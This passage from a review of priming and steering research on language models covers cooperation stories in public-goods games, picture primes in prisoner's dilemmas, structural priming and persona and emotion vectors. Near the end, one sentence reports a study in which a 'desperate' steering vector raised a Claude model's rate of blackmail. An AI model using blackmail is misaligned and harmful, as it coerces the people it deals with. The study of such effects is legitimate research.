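The researchers also had the players repeat the game for five rounds. Average contributions fell from 75% to 55% under the name "Teamwork" and rose from 30% to 45% under "Taxation". *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* interprets this as a priming effect that fades with time, as it does in some human games. But each group had two players from each condition, and they heard the outcome after every round. The average over all four players only went from 52.5% in the first round to 50% in the last, so the players may instead have adjusted to one another.

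The bedtime-story experiment by Großmann and colleagues avoids this problem, because in its main condition all four copies of Llama 3.1 70B read the same story. Over five rounds, the copies contributed 55% of their tokens with no story, and 66% and 72% with the two nonsense stories. With the eight stories about cooperation, they contributed between 71% and 96%, and 86% on average. The cooperation stories thus raised contributions by an average of 31 points over no story, and the nonsense stories raised them by nearly half as much on average. A summary of the *Odyssey* raised contributions no more than the more effective nonsense story did, while a folktale about an old man's sons, whose theme is strength through unity, raised them to 96%.

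The nonsense stories are a better control than no story, but they are not neutral. Großmann and colleagues list the themes of one as curiosity and self-reward, and the theme of the other as creative problem solving. Every story also came with a statement that the story influences the model's behaviour, which is close to an instruction. Since this statement was the same for every story, it cannot by itself explain why one story worked better than another. The control condition in which players are told to maximise their own reward uses an explicit role instruction.

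The cooperation stories lost almost all their advantage over nonsense stories when one of the four players was a dummy that never contributed. Großmann and colleagues report that the other three contributed 61% on average with cooperation stories, 60% with nonsense stories and 49% with no story. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the players respond to each other, because stories that simply made them more generous should have kept some advantage over nonsense. A story might lead players to expect cooperation, or to return it when they see it, and four copies of a model that all do so will keep each other's contributions high. First-round contributions, made before any player has seen what the others do, would separate the story's initial effect from this feedback.

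In another 400 games, each player drew one of the twelve conditions at random. Players told to maximise their own reward earned the most, 91 tokens on average, while readers of the folktale about the sons earned 64. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of whether a prime worked, since a player whose prime makes them give more earns less among selfish partners.

### Kind and aggressive pictures

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, used AI-generated pictures as primes, thirty of a kind and helpful person and thirty of a selfish and aggressive one. Six models that accept images saw one picture at a time and then chose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The rules described a repeated game, but every prompt said there had been no earlier rounds, so the experiment measured only first moves, 200 for each picture.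 The pictures are primes in the strict sense, although they mix selfishness with aggression.

Five of the six models defected more often after the aggressive pictures. The difference was about 10 percentage points in Pixtral 12B, 9 in Qwen 2.5 VL, 5 in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 1 in GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 defected about 79% of the time after either kind of picture.

Ong expresses these differences as values of d, up to 1.97 for Qwen, which look very large next to those from psychology. This is partly because d divides the difference by the variation between pictures, and averaging 200 answers per picture removes most of the noise in a single person's answer. GPT-4o has a d of 1.31 even though its defection rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.6%. The usual formula, applied to Ong's averages and standard deviations, gives about 0.9 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Qwen. Differences in percentage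 points are easier to compare across models and with human results than values of d.

The experiment included no neutral pictures, and comparing the results with those for no picture leads to different conclusions for different models. Qwen defected 40% of the time without a picture, 38% after an aggressive one and 30% after a kind one, so the kind pictures seem to account for most of the difference. Pixtral defected 37% of the time without a picture, 63% after a kind one and 73% after an aggressive one. Both kinds of picture made Pixtral much less cooperative, just as any story made Llama worse at clear-cut moral choices. Testing Pixtral with neutral pictures, such as a chair or a wall, would show how much of the change was due to the behaviour pictured.

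Ong also tried to remove the effect. Starting the question with "Ignoring the image" produced a significant reduction only in GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better, cutting the gap between kind and aggressive pictures from 9 points to 2 in Qwen and from 10 to less than 1 in Pixtral. Both models also defected more often overall when they reasoned. The reasoning may have led to the conclusion that defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other player does, which would reduce the picture's influence.

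### Hostile primes and null results

Nobody appears to have published a version of Srull and Wyer's experiment in which a model unscrambles hostile sentences and then rates Donald. Ong's aggressive pictures are the nearest equivalent for a choice that affects another player. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) is also close, but its primes were numbers with hostile associations. The model saw the request "Think about a number" five times, each time with an answer already filled in, and then had to choose 20 real or fictional guests for a dinner party. In one condition the five numbers were codes used by extremists, such as 88 and 1488. Other conditions used lucky numbers, random numbers or nonsense words. Abram ran each condition 100 times on three Anthropic models.

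Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, chose much the same guests in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more villains and dictators after the extremist codes, and a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted in the same direction, but the shift was two to four times smaller. Abram suggests that Haiku lacks the cultural associations needed to pass the effect on. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish how the effect varies with capability, and they differ in more than size.

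The result is hard to interpret as hostility priming for two reasons. First, Sonnet's lists also became darker after harmless and even lucky numbers, so part of the shift came from the format. The five filled-in answers have the form of demonstrations, although for a different task, and after nonsense words Sonnet answered with more nonsense instead of choosing guests about 40% of the time. Second, a guest list shows which figures the model names after the prime, which is only indirect evidence of how it would treat anyone.

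The clearest failure to find an effect comes from Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They had small models write a scene that would evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness without naming the emotion. With the scene still in the conversation, the models played a gambling game in which they had to learn over 100 rounds that two of four card decks lose money in the long run. On average, emotion made no significant difference to how well they played. Anger had opposite effects in particular set-ups. It made one version of a Qwen 2.5 7B player settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made a similar player based on GPT-oss 20B settle later.

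This null result is weak evidence that there is no effect, because with 18 games per condition, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.93 or more. The game also involves no other person, so we can infer little from it about whether an angry scene would make a model less generous. Such a game would be more useful as a comparison task. If an angry scene lowered gifts to a stranger but did not change card choices, and the experiment had enough games to detect such a change, the effect would appear to be specific to the treatment of others.

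The scenes that Ho and colleagues used are at least close to true primes, because they do not name an emotion or recommend a choice. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, observe that most earlier work instead told the model to "feel" an emotion or added a short emotional sentence to an otherwise tidy instruction.

### Four explanations of one result

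Llama contributed 86% of its tokens after cooperation stories and 69% after nonsense stories. This difference has at least four possible explanations, and only one would make the stories a good test of a cooperation vector.

The model may have a general concept of cooperation that the stories activate and that it also uses when deciding how much to contribute. Structural priming supports the same kind of inference about grammar.

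A second explanation is valence, meaning how pleasant the text is. Pleasant text might make all kinds of nice behaviour more likely, whether or not it mentions cooperation. Shaw and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, since their unpleasant stories changed moral choices without being about morality. Valence fits the results for the cooperation stories less well. In a later version of their paper, Großmann and colleagues scored the sentiment of each story from −1 to 1. The folktale about the sons, which worked best, had the lowest score, −0.04. One of the nonsense stories scored 0.29, higher than six of the eight cooperation stories.

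The model may also have inferred an instruction to cooperate. Someone who tells a story about teamwork and then starts a game probably wants to see teamwork, and the sentence about the story's influence makes this easy to guess. But a model that was only trying to do what the experimenter wanted should have complied when asked to disregard the prime, and in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues and by Ong, such explicit requests mostly failed to remove the prime's effect. This evidence is not decisive, because models often fail to ignore things when asked, and neither experiment used the cooperation stories.

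Finally, the model may be copying words. A story full of "share" and "together" makes these and closely associated words more likely in the text that follows, and the model may give a large contribution simply because that answer goes with them. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reviews evidence that language models may be more prone to this than people are. Großmann and colleagues report a preliminary test in which they kept the stories' vocabulary but removed the narrative. The words alone still increased cooperation, though apparently by less than the full stories did. Some of the effect may therefore be copying, but a list of words about sharing could also activate a concept of cooperation, so the test does not settle the question.

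A different control could separate each pair of explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Control | Result that would favour the first |
|---|---|---|
| Concept or mood | A sad story about people who cooperate, and a cheerful one about a solitary picnic | The sad story raises contributions more |
| Concept or inferred instruction | A statement that the experimenter hopes players will keep their tokens, with both cooperative and neutral stories | The cooperative story still raises contributions more than the neutral one |
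| Concept or word copying | A cooperative story that shares no key words with the game, and the original story's words in random order | The reworded story works and the jumbled words do not |
| Mood or inferred instruction | A description of pleasant scenery with no people and no lesson | The scenery raises contributions |
| Mood or word copying | The same scenery, and a dry report on share prices and pooled data | The scenery works and the report does not |
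| Inferred instruction or word copying | A story full of the word "all", followed by the question of how many tokens the player will keep | The number kept goes down, where copying "all" would push it up |

The rewording could follow experiments on word meaning. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports a test of ambiguous words such as "post", which can mean mail or a job. One prime was a sentence about a man who accepted a post in an accountancy firm, and its control replaced "post" with "job" to change the word but keep the meaning. For cooperation, one version of a story could use the game's own words, such as "share" and "contribute", and another could use "split" and "chip in". If both versions raise contributions equally, the effect does not depend on repeating the game's vocabulary.

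More than one of these explanations can be true at once, so such controls will usually show that each accounts for part of the effect. If a cooperative story adds 20 points, its jumbled words might add 6 and a story about a cheerful picnic might add 4. Subtracting both and crediting the remaining 10 to the concept would be a mistake, because the effects of the picnic and the jumbled words may overlap, and one may strengthen the other. An experimenter would need to vary mood, vocabulary and theme independently, with several stories for every combination. Running the same stories in the Dictator Game would also rule out changed expectations of the other players as an explanation.

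Even if a sad, reworded story about cooperation passes all of these tests, the model could still represent cooperation between characters and generosity with its own tokens along two separate directions that are linked in a later layer. It would then contribute the same amount as if a single direction carried both.

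## Sentence-structure priming, from behaviour to steering vectors

We cannot tell from a model's answers whether a cooperative story and a generous choice depend on the same direction. Researchers have come closest to answering this kind of question for grammar. They computed steering vectors from priming sentences, added them to a model that had read no prime, and compared the effect with that of the primes as text. The vectors reproduce the basic priming effect but not the way it varies from verb to verb.

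Grammar is an easier case than values. "Gave her a book" and "gave a book to her" mean the same thing, so a model's choice between them doesn't depend on payoffs or on predictions about another player.

### Measuring the effect in models

In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) primed language models by training them a little further. They trained each of 75 small LSTMs, an older type of language model, on 20 sentences with the same structure, then measured how much more predictable other sentences became. If training on structure X makes structure Y more predictable, the model presumably represents the two similarly, and the size of the change measures how similar the representations are. The researchers had to correct this measure for how predictable each structure was before the extra training, because structures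 that started out less predictable improved more.

The models seemed to group relative clauses together. Training on sentences like "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country" helped more with other kinds of relative clause than with sentences like "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country". However, networks with no earlier training grouped them just as well after the same 20 sentences. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the word "and" was responsible, since it appeared in every comparison sentence and in no relative clause. For narrower groups, such as a single type of relative clause, the trained models did better than the untrained ones, which is better evidence that they had learned something abstract.

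Further training changes a model's weights, whereas a prime in the context leaves them alone. A change in behaviour that comes from the context alone is called in-context learning. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured this kind of priming with the formula

PE(X) = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

T_X is a target sentence with structure X, P_X is a prime with the same structure, and P_Y is that prime reworded into the other structure, Y. The table shows an invented example, with the probability of each target in billionths.

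| Target | After "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" | After "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher gave her a book | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The teacher gave a book to her | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The priming effect is log(3.0/2.0) = 0.41 for the double-object target and log(1.2/1.0) = 0.18 for the prepositional one. Their sum, 0.59, is the change in the log-odds of choosing the double-object form, because the odds rise from 2.0/1.2 to 3.0/1.0. Checking each effect separately is important because a prime can make both targets more likely, including the one that doesn't share its structure. For example, if the double-object prime had raised the prepositional target to 1.3, that target's effect would be log(1.2/1.3) = −0.08.

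In the core test, Sinclair and colleagues used primes and targets that had almost nothing in common except their structure, such as "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "The professor sent the tea to the band". These sentences share no nouns or verbs, and their articles and prepositions differ. The researchers also excluded words that people associate with each other, and paired every target with ten different primes. GPT-2-large still showed priming for both structures. A matching prime made the target more likely than a mismatched one did in 72% of double-object pairs and 65% of prepositional pairs.

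Relaxing these controls made the effect much larger. It increased when the prime and target had related meanings, and increased more when they shared words. For double-object sentences, repeating only words such as "the" had a greater effect than repeating the verb. Nonsense primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" weakened the double-object effect and made the prepositional-object effect negative, although such sentences prime people about as well as sensible ones. So the model's representation of structure is not fully separate from its representation of words and meaning. Similarly, the theme, mood and vocabulary of a cooperation story would probably all contribute to any vector taken from it.

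Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found lopsided effects in larger models, with about seven billion parameters. In the strictest test, only 26 to 38% of items showed priming in both directions. This was partly due to how priming was measured. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" share their first four words, so any effect a prime has on the probability of "The girl gave the" counts for one structure and against the other. Measuring only from the point where the sentences diverge reduced the problem. In a money game, this is a reason to compare only the probabilities of the possible gifts, leaving out any words that lead up to them.

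Researchers have also looked for priming based on word meaning, as when "doctor" primes "nurse". In *Semantic Priming in GPT*, Colombi and Strapparava (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a single word followed by one of 250 sentences with a gap, such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes". The prime was either related to the intended answer, "above", or unrelated to it ("below" or "postage"). OpenAI's interface listed only the 15 most likely alternatives at each step, and the intended word's probability could not be recovered for 40% of the prompts. The related prime had a significant effect in the 127 pairs with both probabilities, but not after the researchers statistically estimated the missing values (p = 0.088). Neither analysis is satisfactory, because a word is most likely to be missing when its probability is low. If "above" is listed after a related prime but not after an unrelated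 one, the complete-pairs analysis discards that sentence, even though it shows a strong effect. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem because the probability of every token is available.

### Why surprising primes have a stronger effect

"Give" appears more often in "gave her a book" than in "gave a book to her", while other verbs favour the second structure. In people, a prime has a stronger effect when its structure is unusual for its verb, so "gave a book to her" is the stronger prime. Psychologists call this the inverse frequency effect, and it bears on a long dispute about why priming happens.

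According to the transient activation theory, using a structure leaves its representation active for a short time, which makes it easier to use again. In its standard form, this theory does not predict that a surprising prime leaves more activation than an expected one. According to the implicit learning theory, people constantly predict what they will hear next and correct their expectations when they are wrong. Suppose someone expects the double-object form with probability 0.8 and corrects a tenth of each error. Hearing that form raises the expectation by 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02, while hearing the other, more surprising form lowers it by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is four times as much. Implicit learning therefore predicts the inverse frequency effect, though both processes may operate in the same person.

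In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) looked for the effect in language models, using 22 verbs and 92,400 combinations of prime and target. They defined a verb's bias as the share of probability a model gives to the prepositional form without a prime. For Llama 2 13B, the lines they fitted to sentences with a pronoun imply the following preferences for a prepositional target.

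| Prime | Verb with bias 0.2 | Verb with bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | 42% | 39% |
| Double-object | 24% | 18% |

The values in each row fall from left to right, as the inverse frequency effect predicts. A prepositional prime raises the preference for the prepositional form more when the prime's verb usually avoids that form, and a double-object prime lowers it more when the prime's verb usually prefers the prepositional form. The inverse frequency effect is 3 to 6 points, compared with about 20 points for the priming itself.

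Priming appeared in every GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 model the researchers tested, but not in older LSTM networks. The inverse frequency effect was absent in GPT-2 and uneven across the three Llama 2 models. It was clearest in GPT-3, the largest model, though even there it was clear only in sentences with pronouns, which are more common in ordinary text. As a check, the researchers also trained the smallest GPT-2 on single primes. This kind of training changes a model more after larger errors, and the effect appeared as expected.

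Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that larger models compute something like an error signal as they read, and that in-context learning is a form of error-driven learning, at least in this case. Jumelet and colleagues also found stronger priming after surprising primes, but they point to human writing as another possible origin of the pattern, since the people who wrote it were subject to the same effect. A model trained to imitate that writing could learn, without computing any error, that an unusual structure tends to recur. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the next step was to look inside the model.

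### From primes to a vector

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could replace the primes. It used the same 22 verbs and three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The results were similar in all three, and the figures below come from the largest, Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. The procedure had five steps.

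1. Choose a verb and a structure, and string together several sentences that contain both but share no other nouns or verbs.
2. Record the activation at the verb of the last sentence, where the model has read the primes but has not yet chosen a structure.
3. Average the activations from ten such sequences to get one vector.
4. Take a new sentence with a different verb and no prime before it, and add the vector to the activation at its verb, in the same layer.
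5. Compare the probabilities of the prepositional and double-object versions of the new sentence with and without the vector.

The researchers made 50 vectors for each combination of verb and structure, 2,200 in all, and tested them on 250 pairs of target sentences for each target verb. They tried six layers between 5 and 35.

At layer 10 the vectors did not work. For most target verbs, vectors from prepositional and double-object primes could shift the preference in the same direction. From layer 15 onwards, for every verb, vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional form and vectors from double-object primes lowered it.

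From about layer 5, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which structure the primes had, even for verbs it had not seen in training. Read-out therefore held at layer 10 even though sufficiency failed, so missing information about the primes does not explain the failure. An experimenter who tested a cooperation vector only at such a layer could wrongly conclude that primes and vectors are unrelated.

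The way the researchers built the vectors may also have contributed. The usual difference-in-means method subtracts one average from another, but these vectors are plain averages. They contain everything typical of an activation at that verb, including features unrelated to the structure of the primes. If these shared features are large enough, both kinds of vector will push the model the same way, as they did at layer 10. Subtracting the double-object average from the prepositional average for the same verb would cancel the shared features.

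### Editing verb bias inside the vector

Zhou and colleagues (2026) next asked whether the vectors carry the bias of the verb they came from. This is a matter of degree, whereas most earlier interventions on grammar dealt with either-or features such as singular and plural. They reduced each vector from 5,120 numbers to 50 that captured most of the variation, and fitted a regression that predicts verb bias from these. The regression's coefficients β define a direction. To change the predicted value from ŷ to y*, the researchers made the smallest possible edit to the reduced vector z:

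z' = z + (y* − ŷ) β / ‖β‖²

This works like the earlier formula for setting a projection to a chosen value, but it changes the steering vector before it is added to the model. For example, if the prediction is 2z₁ + z₂ and z = (1, 1), the predicted value is 3. Moving it to −2 requires a change of −5. Since β = (2, 1) and ‖β‖² = 5, the edit subtracts (2, 1) and leaves (−1, 0), which gives a prediction of −2. For verb bias, the researchers made the same kind of edit on a transformed scale, because the bias must stay between 0 and 1.

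With unedited vectors, the preference for the prepositional form rose with the bias of the verb in the primes. As expected, flipping each bias, so that 0.8 became 0.2, reversed this trend, and setting every bias to the same extreme almost eliminated it. Moving a vector along this direction thus changes the model's choices in a graded and predictable way.

With only 22 verbs, a regression can learn which verb is which, so the researchers fitted it on 21 verbs and predicted the bias of the one left out, repeating this for each verb. The correlation between predicted and actual bias was weak up to layer 7 and reached about 0.8 around layer 10. The edits already changed behaviour at layer 5, where the direction may partly reflect these particular verbs instead of verb bias in general.

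The unedited vectors reproduce priming but not the inverse frequency effect. Primes given to the same model as text produced falling lines, meaning that a prepositional prime has a stronger effect if its verb usually takes the other form. The line for the vectors rises, so a prepositional prime turned into a vector tends to have a stronger effect if its verb usually takes the prepositional form. This difference is a problem for the idea that the vectors work the same way as primes.

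The procedure may explain this result. The last sentence in each sequence uses the same verb as the primes, so the recorded activation includes that verb's own preference, which step 4 adds to a different verb. A vector taken from a verb that favours the prepositional form will push the new sentence towards that form. Subtracting the activation at the same verb without primes would remove this preference and leave only what the primes had changed. If the inverse frequency effect then appeared, the problem would be how the researchers extracted the vectors, and steering could still capture the effect.

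### An error signal that injection does not use

The vectors might lack the inverse frequency effect because they contain no information about error. To check this, Zhou and colleagues (2026) defined the error for each prime as

e = b − s

where b is the verb's bias towards the prepositional form, and s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one. If b is 0.2, a prepositional prime gives an error of −0.8 and a double-object prime gives 0.2. A negative error calls for a correction towards the prepositional form, and a positive one for a correction towards the double-object form.

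A regression could predict this error for unseen verbs, with a correlation of up to 0.91 in the middle layers. Much of this success must come from the structure of the primes, because e is always negative for prepositional primes and always positive for double-object ones. If the researchers calculated the correlation over all 44 combinations of verb and structure, a regression that distinguished the two structures but ranked the verbs at random would score about 0.75. They acknowledge that prime structure dominates e.

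Editing the error had no effect at layer 10, but from layer 15 it changed the model's choices in the pattern the researchers had predicted. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose only that lowering e by some amount raises the prepositional preference by k times that amount. After a double-object prime, where e = b, the three edits then have these effects:

| Edit | Change in e | Change in prepositional preference |
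|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign | −2b | 2kb |
| Set e to −1 | −1 − b | k + kb |
| Set e to 1 | 1 − b | −k + kb |

Each effect increases with b, and the flip has the steepest slope. The researchers predicted and found essentially this pattern, apart from an expected flattening in the last row, where the preference is already low and cannot fall much further. But the slopes arise because the edits are larger for some verbs than for others, and any direction that steadily pushes the model towards one structure would produce them. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the model's choices, but not that the model uses it to calculate how far to adapt.

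The unedited vectors are another reason for this caution. They contain whatever error information the regression picked up, but adding them to a new sentence does not make surprising primes more effective. Information can be present in a vector, and can even be manipulated, without contributing to the vector's ordinary effect as expected.

### Partly sufficient, but not equivalent

These results partly support sufficiency. Without any prime in the context, the vectors shifted the preference in the right direction for all 22 verbs, which is a strong result for a single addition at a single token. But Zhou and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction as a success. A vector that shifted the preference by 2 points would have passed even if the primes shifted it by 20, so the result does not show what share of the primes' effect the vectors reproduce. The experiments also did not test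 necessity, which would require removing the relevant component while the primes are still in the context.

A vector is equivalent to a prime only if it matches the prime's effects in detail, including which primes work best. The opposite slopes are evidence against equivalence, and the average for each structure would not have revealed them. However, the comparison depends on two separate studies. The evidence for the inverse frequency effect in text comes from the earlier paper, which used a single prime before each target and found a modest effect that was clear only with pronouns. A better test would use the same sequences as text and as vectors, on the same targets.

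Zhou and colleagues (2026) limit their conclusion to vectors extracted by their procedure. They recorded activations only at the target verb, but the error may become available elsewhere. For instance, it may become available at the token after the first object, where the presence or absence of "to" reveals the structure. Other ways of extracting a vector, or using several vectors at once, might recover the missing effect. Their regressions would also miss any information the model does not encode linearly.

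Within these limits, they propose a link to the two theories of human priming. Adding a vector resembles transient activation, since it leaves the model in a state that favours one structure. Implicit learning may correspond to a temporary change in the computation itself, which a single vector cannot produce. They cite theoretical work in which part of a context's influence is equivalent to a small change in the weights. If a layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix W, adding a vector v to x changes the result by Wv, whatever x is. If the context instead has the effect of adding a simple matrix abᵀ to W, the result changes by a(b·x), which depends on x.

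The proposal is plausible, but it isn't needed to explain the missing effect. The researchers had a separate vector for each verb and structure, so adding vectors could still have produced the effect if those from surprising primes had been stronger than the others. A better argument for a change in the computation would be that the same prime affects different targets in ways that no fixed vector can match.

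### Two effects in different places

Newer work suggests that the choice of token matters a great deal. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models with sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Until "ran", the deer seems to be what the man hunted. Even after being ruled out, this reading made the models more inclined to treat "the baby" as the object in a new sentence beginning "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

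The same sentences also had an opposite effect, leading the models to expect the corrected structure, more strongly when the correction had been more surprising. The first effect resembles transient activation and the second resembles error-driven learning, and Ding found that they come from different parts of the sentence. In nine models, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from a version that has a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This removed about 63% of the first effect on average, and nearly all of it in the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods", where the second effect comes from, removed almost none of the first effect.

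A vector taken at one token could therefore capture one of these effects and miss the other, a possibility Zhou and colleagues raise about their own method. Ding also tried a smaller intervention, moving the activations at "the deer" along the single direction that best separates objects from subjects. This removed more of the effect than moving them along random directions in only three of seven models, and it removed less than replacing the whole activation in six. Even a basic grammatical role like "object" does not seem to lie along a single direction.

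The first effect is also a reason to doubt that a model can disregard a prime. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the odds of Thursday against Monday in eight of nine models were still 2 to 10 times as high as in a control where Thursday was the day of a dinner. Later words can correct an earlier statement without erasing the activations it produced. This may help explain why telling models to ignore a story or a picture had so little effect in the moral and cooperative tasks.

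### From sentence structure to values

Sentence-structure priming does not show whether a model has a general direction for generosity. A prepositional prime is an example of the structure the experimenter measures next, so it is close to a demonstration. Zhou and colleagues describe their primes this way, as examples of an implied task, "repeat the structure". A story about sailors sharing water has to influence a choice about tokens through something more general, and a model could be good at repeating structures without connecting the story to the choice.

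The method used to study grammar transfers to values better than the finding does. An experimenter could record a model's activations just before it names its gift, after generous stories and after matched neutral ones, and add the difference to its activations when it plays the same game without a story. The vector would then come from the primes themselves, whereas most existing vectors for values come from role instructions. The experimenter should also compare the effects of individual stories, since the main disagreement between the effects of text and vector on grammar was not visible in the averages.

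A value-related version of the inverse frequency effect could supply that comparison. It would use four stories, in which either a notorious miser or a famously generous man shares his water or refuses to. If the model adapts to surprise, a miser who shares should raise gifts more than a generous man who shares, and a generous man who refuses should lower them more than a miser who refuses. If the model instead associates each character with stinginess or generosity, the generous man's stories should lead to larger gifts than the miser's, whether he shares or refuses. A vector could raise gifts by the right amount on average and still follow the second pattern when the stories follow the first.

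## Internal directions for generosity, character traits and emotions

Most steering vectors for values come from role instructions. The usual kind is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model answers the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations in the two cases. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied this method to 53 traits.

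Adding such a vector usually changes the model's behavior. It is harder to show that a story without instructions shifts activations in the same direction, or that the vector represents the trait it is named after.

### Reading traits from activations

Sun and Zhang tested whether prompts move activations along their altruism vector. In each of six games, they collected 50 answers from Qwen 2.5-7B under each of five altruistic prefixes, five self-interested prefixes and no prefix. Compared with no prefix, the altruistic prefixes raised the average projection onto the vector, and a second model rated the answers as more altruistic. The self-interested prefixes barely changed either measure.

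This result is partly circular, because the vector came from role instructions of the same kind, such as "focus on what would most benefit other people". The projection is also averaged over the tokens of the answer, so if a prefix makes the model write about kindness, those words will raise the projection. Measuring at the last token of the prompt would show the prefix's effect before the model writes anything.

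*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested system prompts that call for a trait at five levels. Projections onto the trait's vector rose roughly linearly with the level, so a vector can measure the strength of an instruction as well as its presence. But measuring a trait well does not guarantee that a vector can steer behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well the resulting vector worked.

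An experimenter can also build a vector from a description of somebody else. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses models without instruction tuning, which continue the text they are given. The text describes a man called Alex as either malicious or ethical, then starts a sentence about what he would do in some situation. The text doesn't tell the model how to act, so the vector is less likely to include a component for complying with a request.

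### Dialogue and conversation without a role

Vectors built from role instructions do respond to some texts without instructions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 385 pairs of opposite traits in Qwen 2.5-7B, the model that Sun and Zhang used. To get the vector for cunning, for example, they told the model it was a particular cunning fictional character. They then gave the model lines spoken by 256 other characters and compared the vectors' readings with volunteers' ratings of those characters.

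The lines contained almost no trait words, yet the readings agreed with the ratings for 95% of the characters, with a median correlation of 0.33. For the 195 trait pairs that the model and people organise most similarly, the median was 0.40. These correlations are modest and could partly reflect a profile that most fictional characters share, but a vector that responded only to instructions would not produce them.

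In one error, Little John's blunt lines registered as cold, although people see him as a warm companion. The vectors apparently reflect how a character talks more than what the character is like, so a story about gruff sailors who share their water might register as unkind.

The trait vectors also overlap heavily. Two axes account for 59% of the variation among them, and one axis groups kind–cruel and forgiving–vengeful with joyful–miserable and sunny–gloomy. A friendly story could therefore score as kind just because it is cheerful. Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses any of these directions.

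Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that conversation can move a model along a direction for character. They studied three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, much larger than most in this literature. They had each model play many roles, then subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average when the model behaved normally. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual helpful character.

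The researchers then had other models play users in long conversations with the model under study, which had no system prompt. Its activations stayed near the normal end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of a user's message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So the latest message seems to matter more than the model's earlier position in determining where a reply falls.

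In some of these messages, the user asked for a particular voice, so these resemble role instructions. In others, the user only revealed distress, such as one whose hands had shaken in a pottery class. These are closer to primes, but the model was replying to the message itself rather than doing a separate task. A true priming test would follow the pottery message with a money game and measure the projection just before the model chose how much to give.

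### Emotions

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared two ways of making vectors for 20 emotions, including hostility. In one, a model wrote stories in response to emotional prompts. In the other, it only read short emotional passages, which is much closer to priming. Both methods subtract the average activation for neutral text.

The reading method gave less distinct emotion vectors than the writing method. Jeong measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the average cosine between different emotions was 0.60 with the reading method and 0.44 with the writing method. Reading a hostile passage may therefore affect the model's activations less specifically than writing one. But the writing method also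 used more texts (ten per emotion instead of three) and took activations from the middle of a text instead of its last token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading.

Steering with these vectors shifted the emotional tone of the output as expected in 37 of 40 cases, according to a separate emotion classifier. Jeong also reports large increases in the projection onto each emotion's vector, but these are weak evidence because adding a vector raises the projection onto it almost by definition.

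Adding an emotion vector can change a model's conduct as well as its tone, at least in Anthropic's model Claude. Jeong cites an earlier Anthropic study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude, in which adding a "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% and adding a "calm" vector reduced it to zero. A change of tone alone does not show how a model will treat people.

The usual method is hard to apply to hostile traits because a model may refuse to act them out. When Zeng and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to be evil, it produced no usable examples. They had to extract the vector from a further-trained version of the model, but the vector still worked in the original. Hostile passages written by people would avoid this problem, since the model would only have to read them.

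### One word in the Dictator Game

Zhang and colleagues studied in more detail what happens inside a model when it makes a generous choice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B $100 to divide and told it to answer with a whole number only. They calculated the average gift from its ten most likely next tokens, keeping only valid amounts and weighting each by its probability. The model gave $46.40 when the prompt called it simply "a decision maker". Adding "generous" raised this only to $49.10, while "selfish" lowered it to $22.10.

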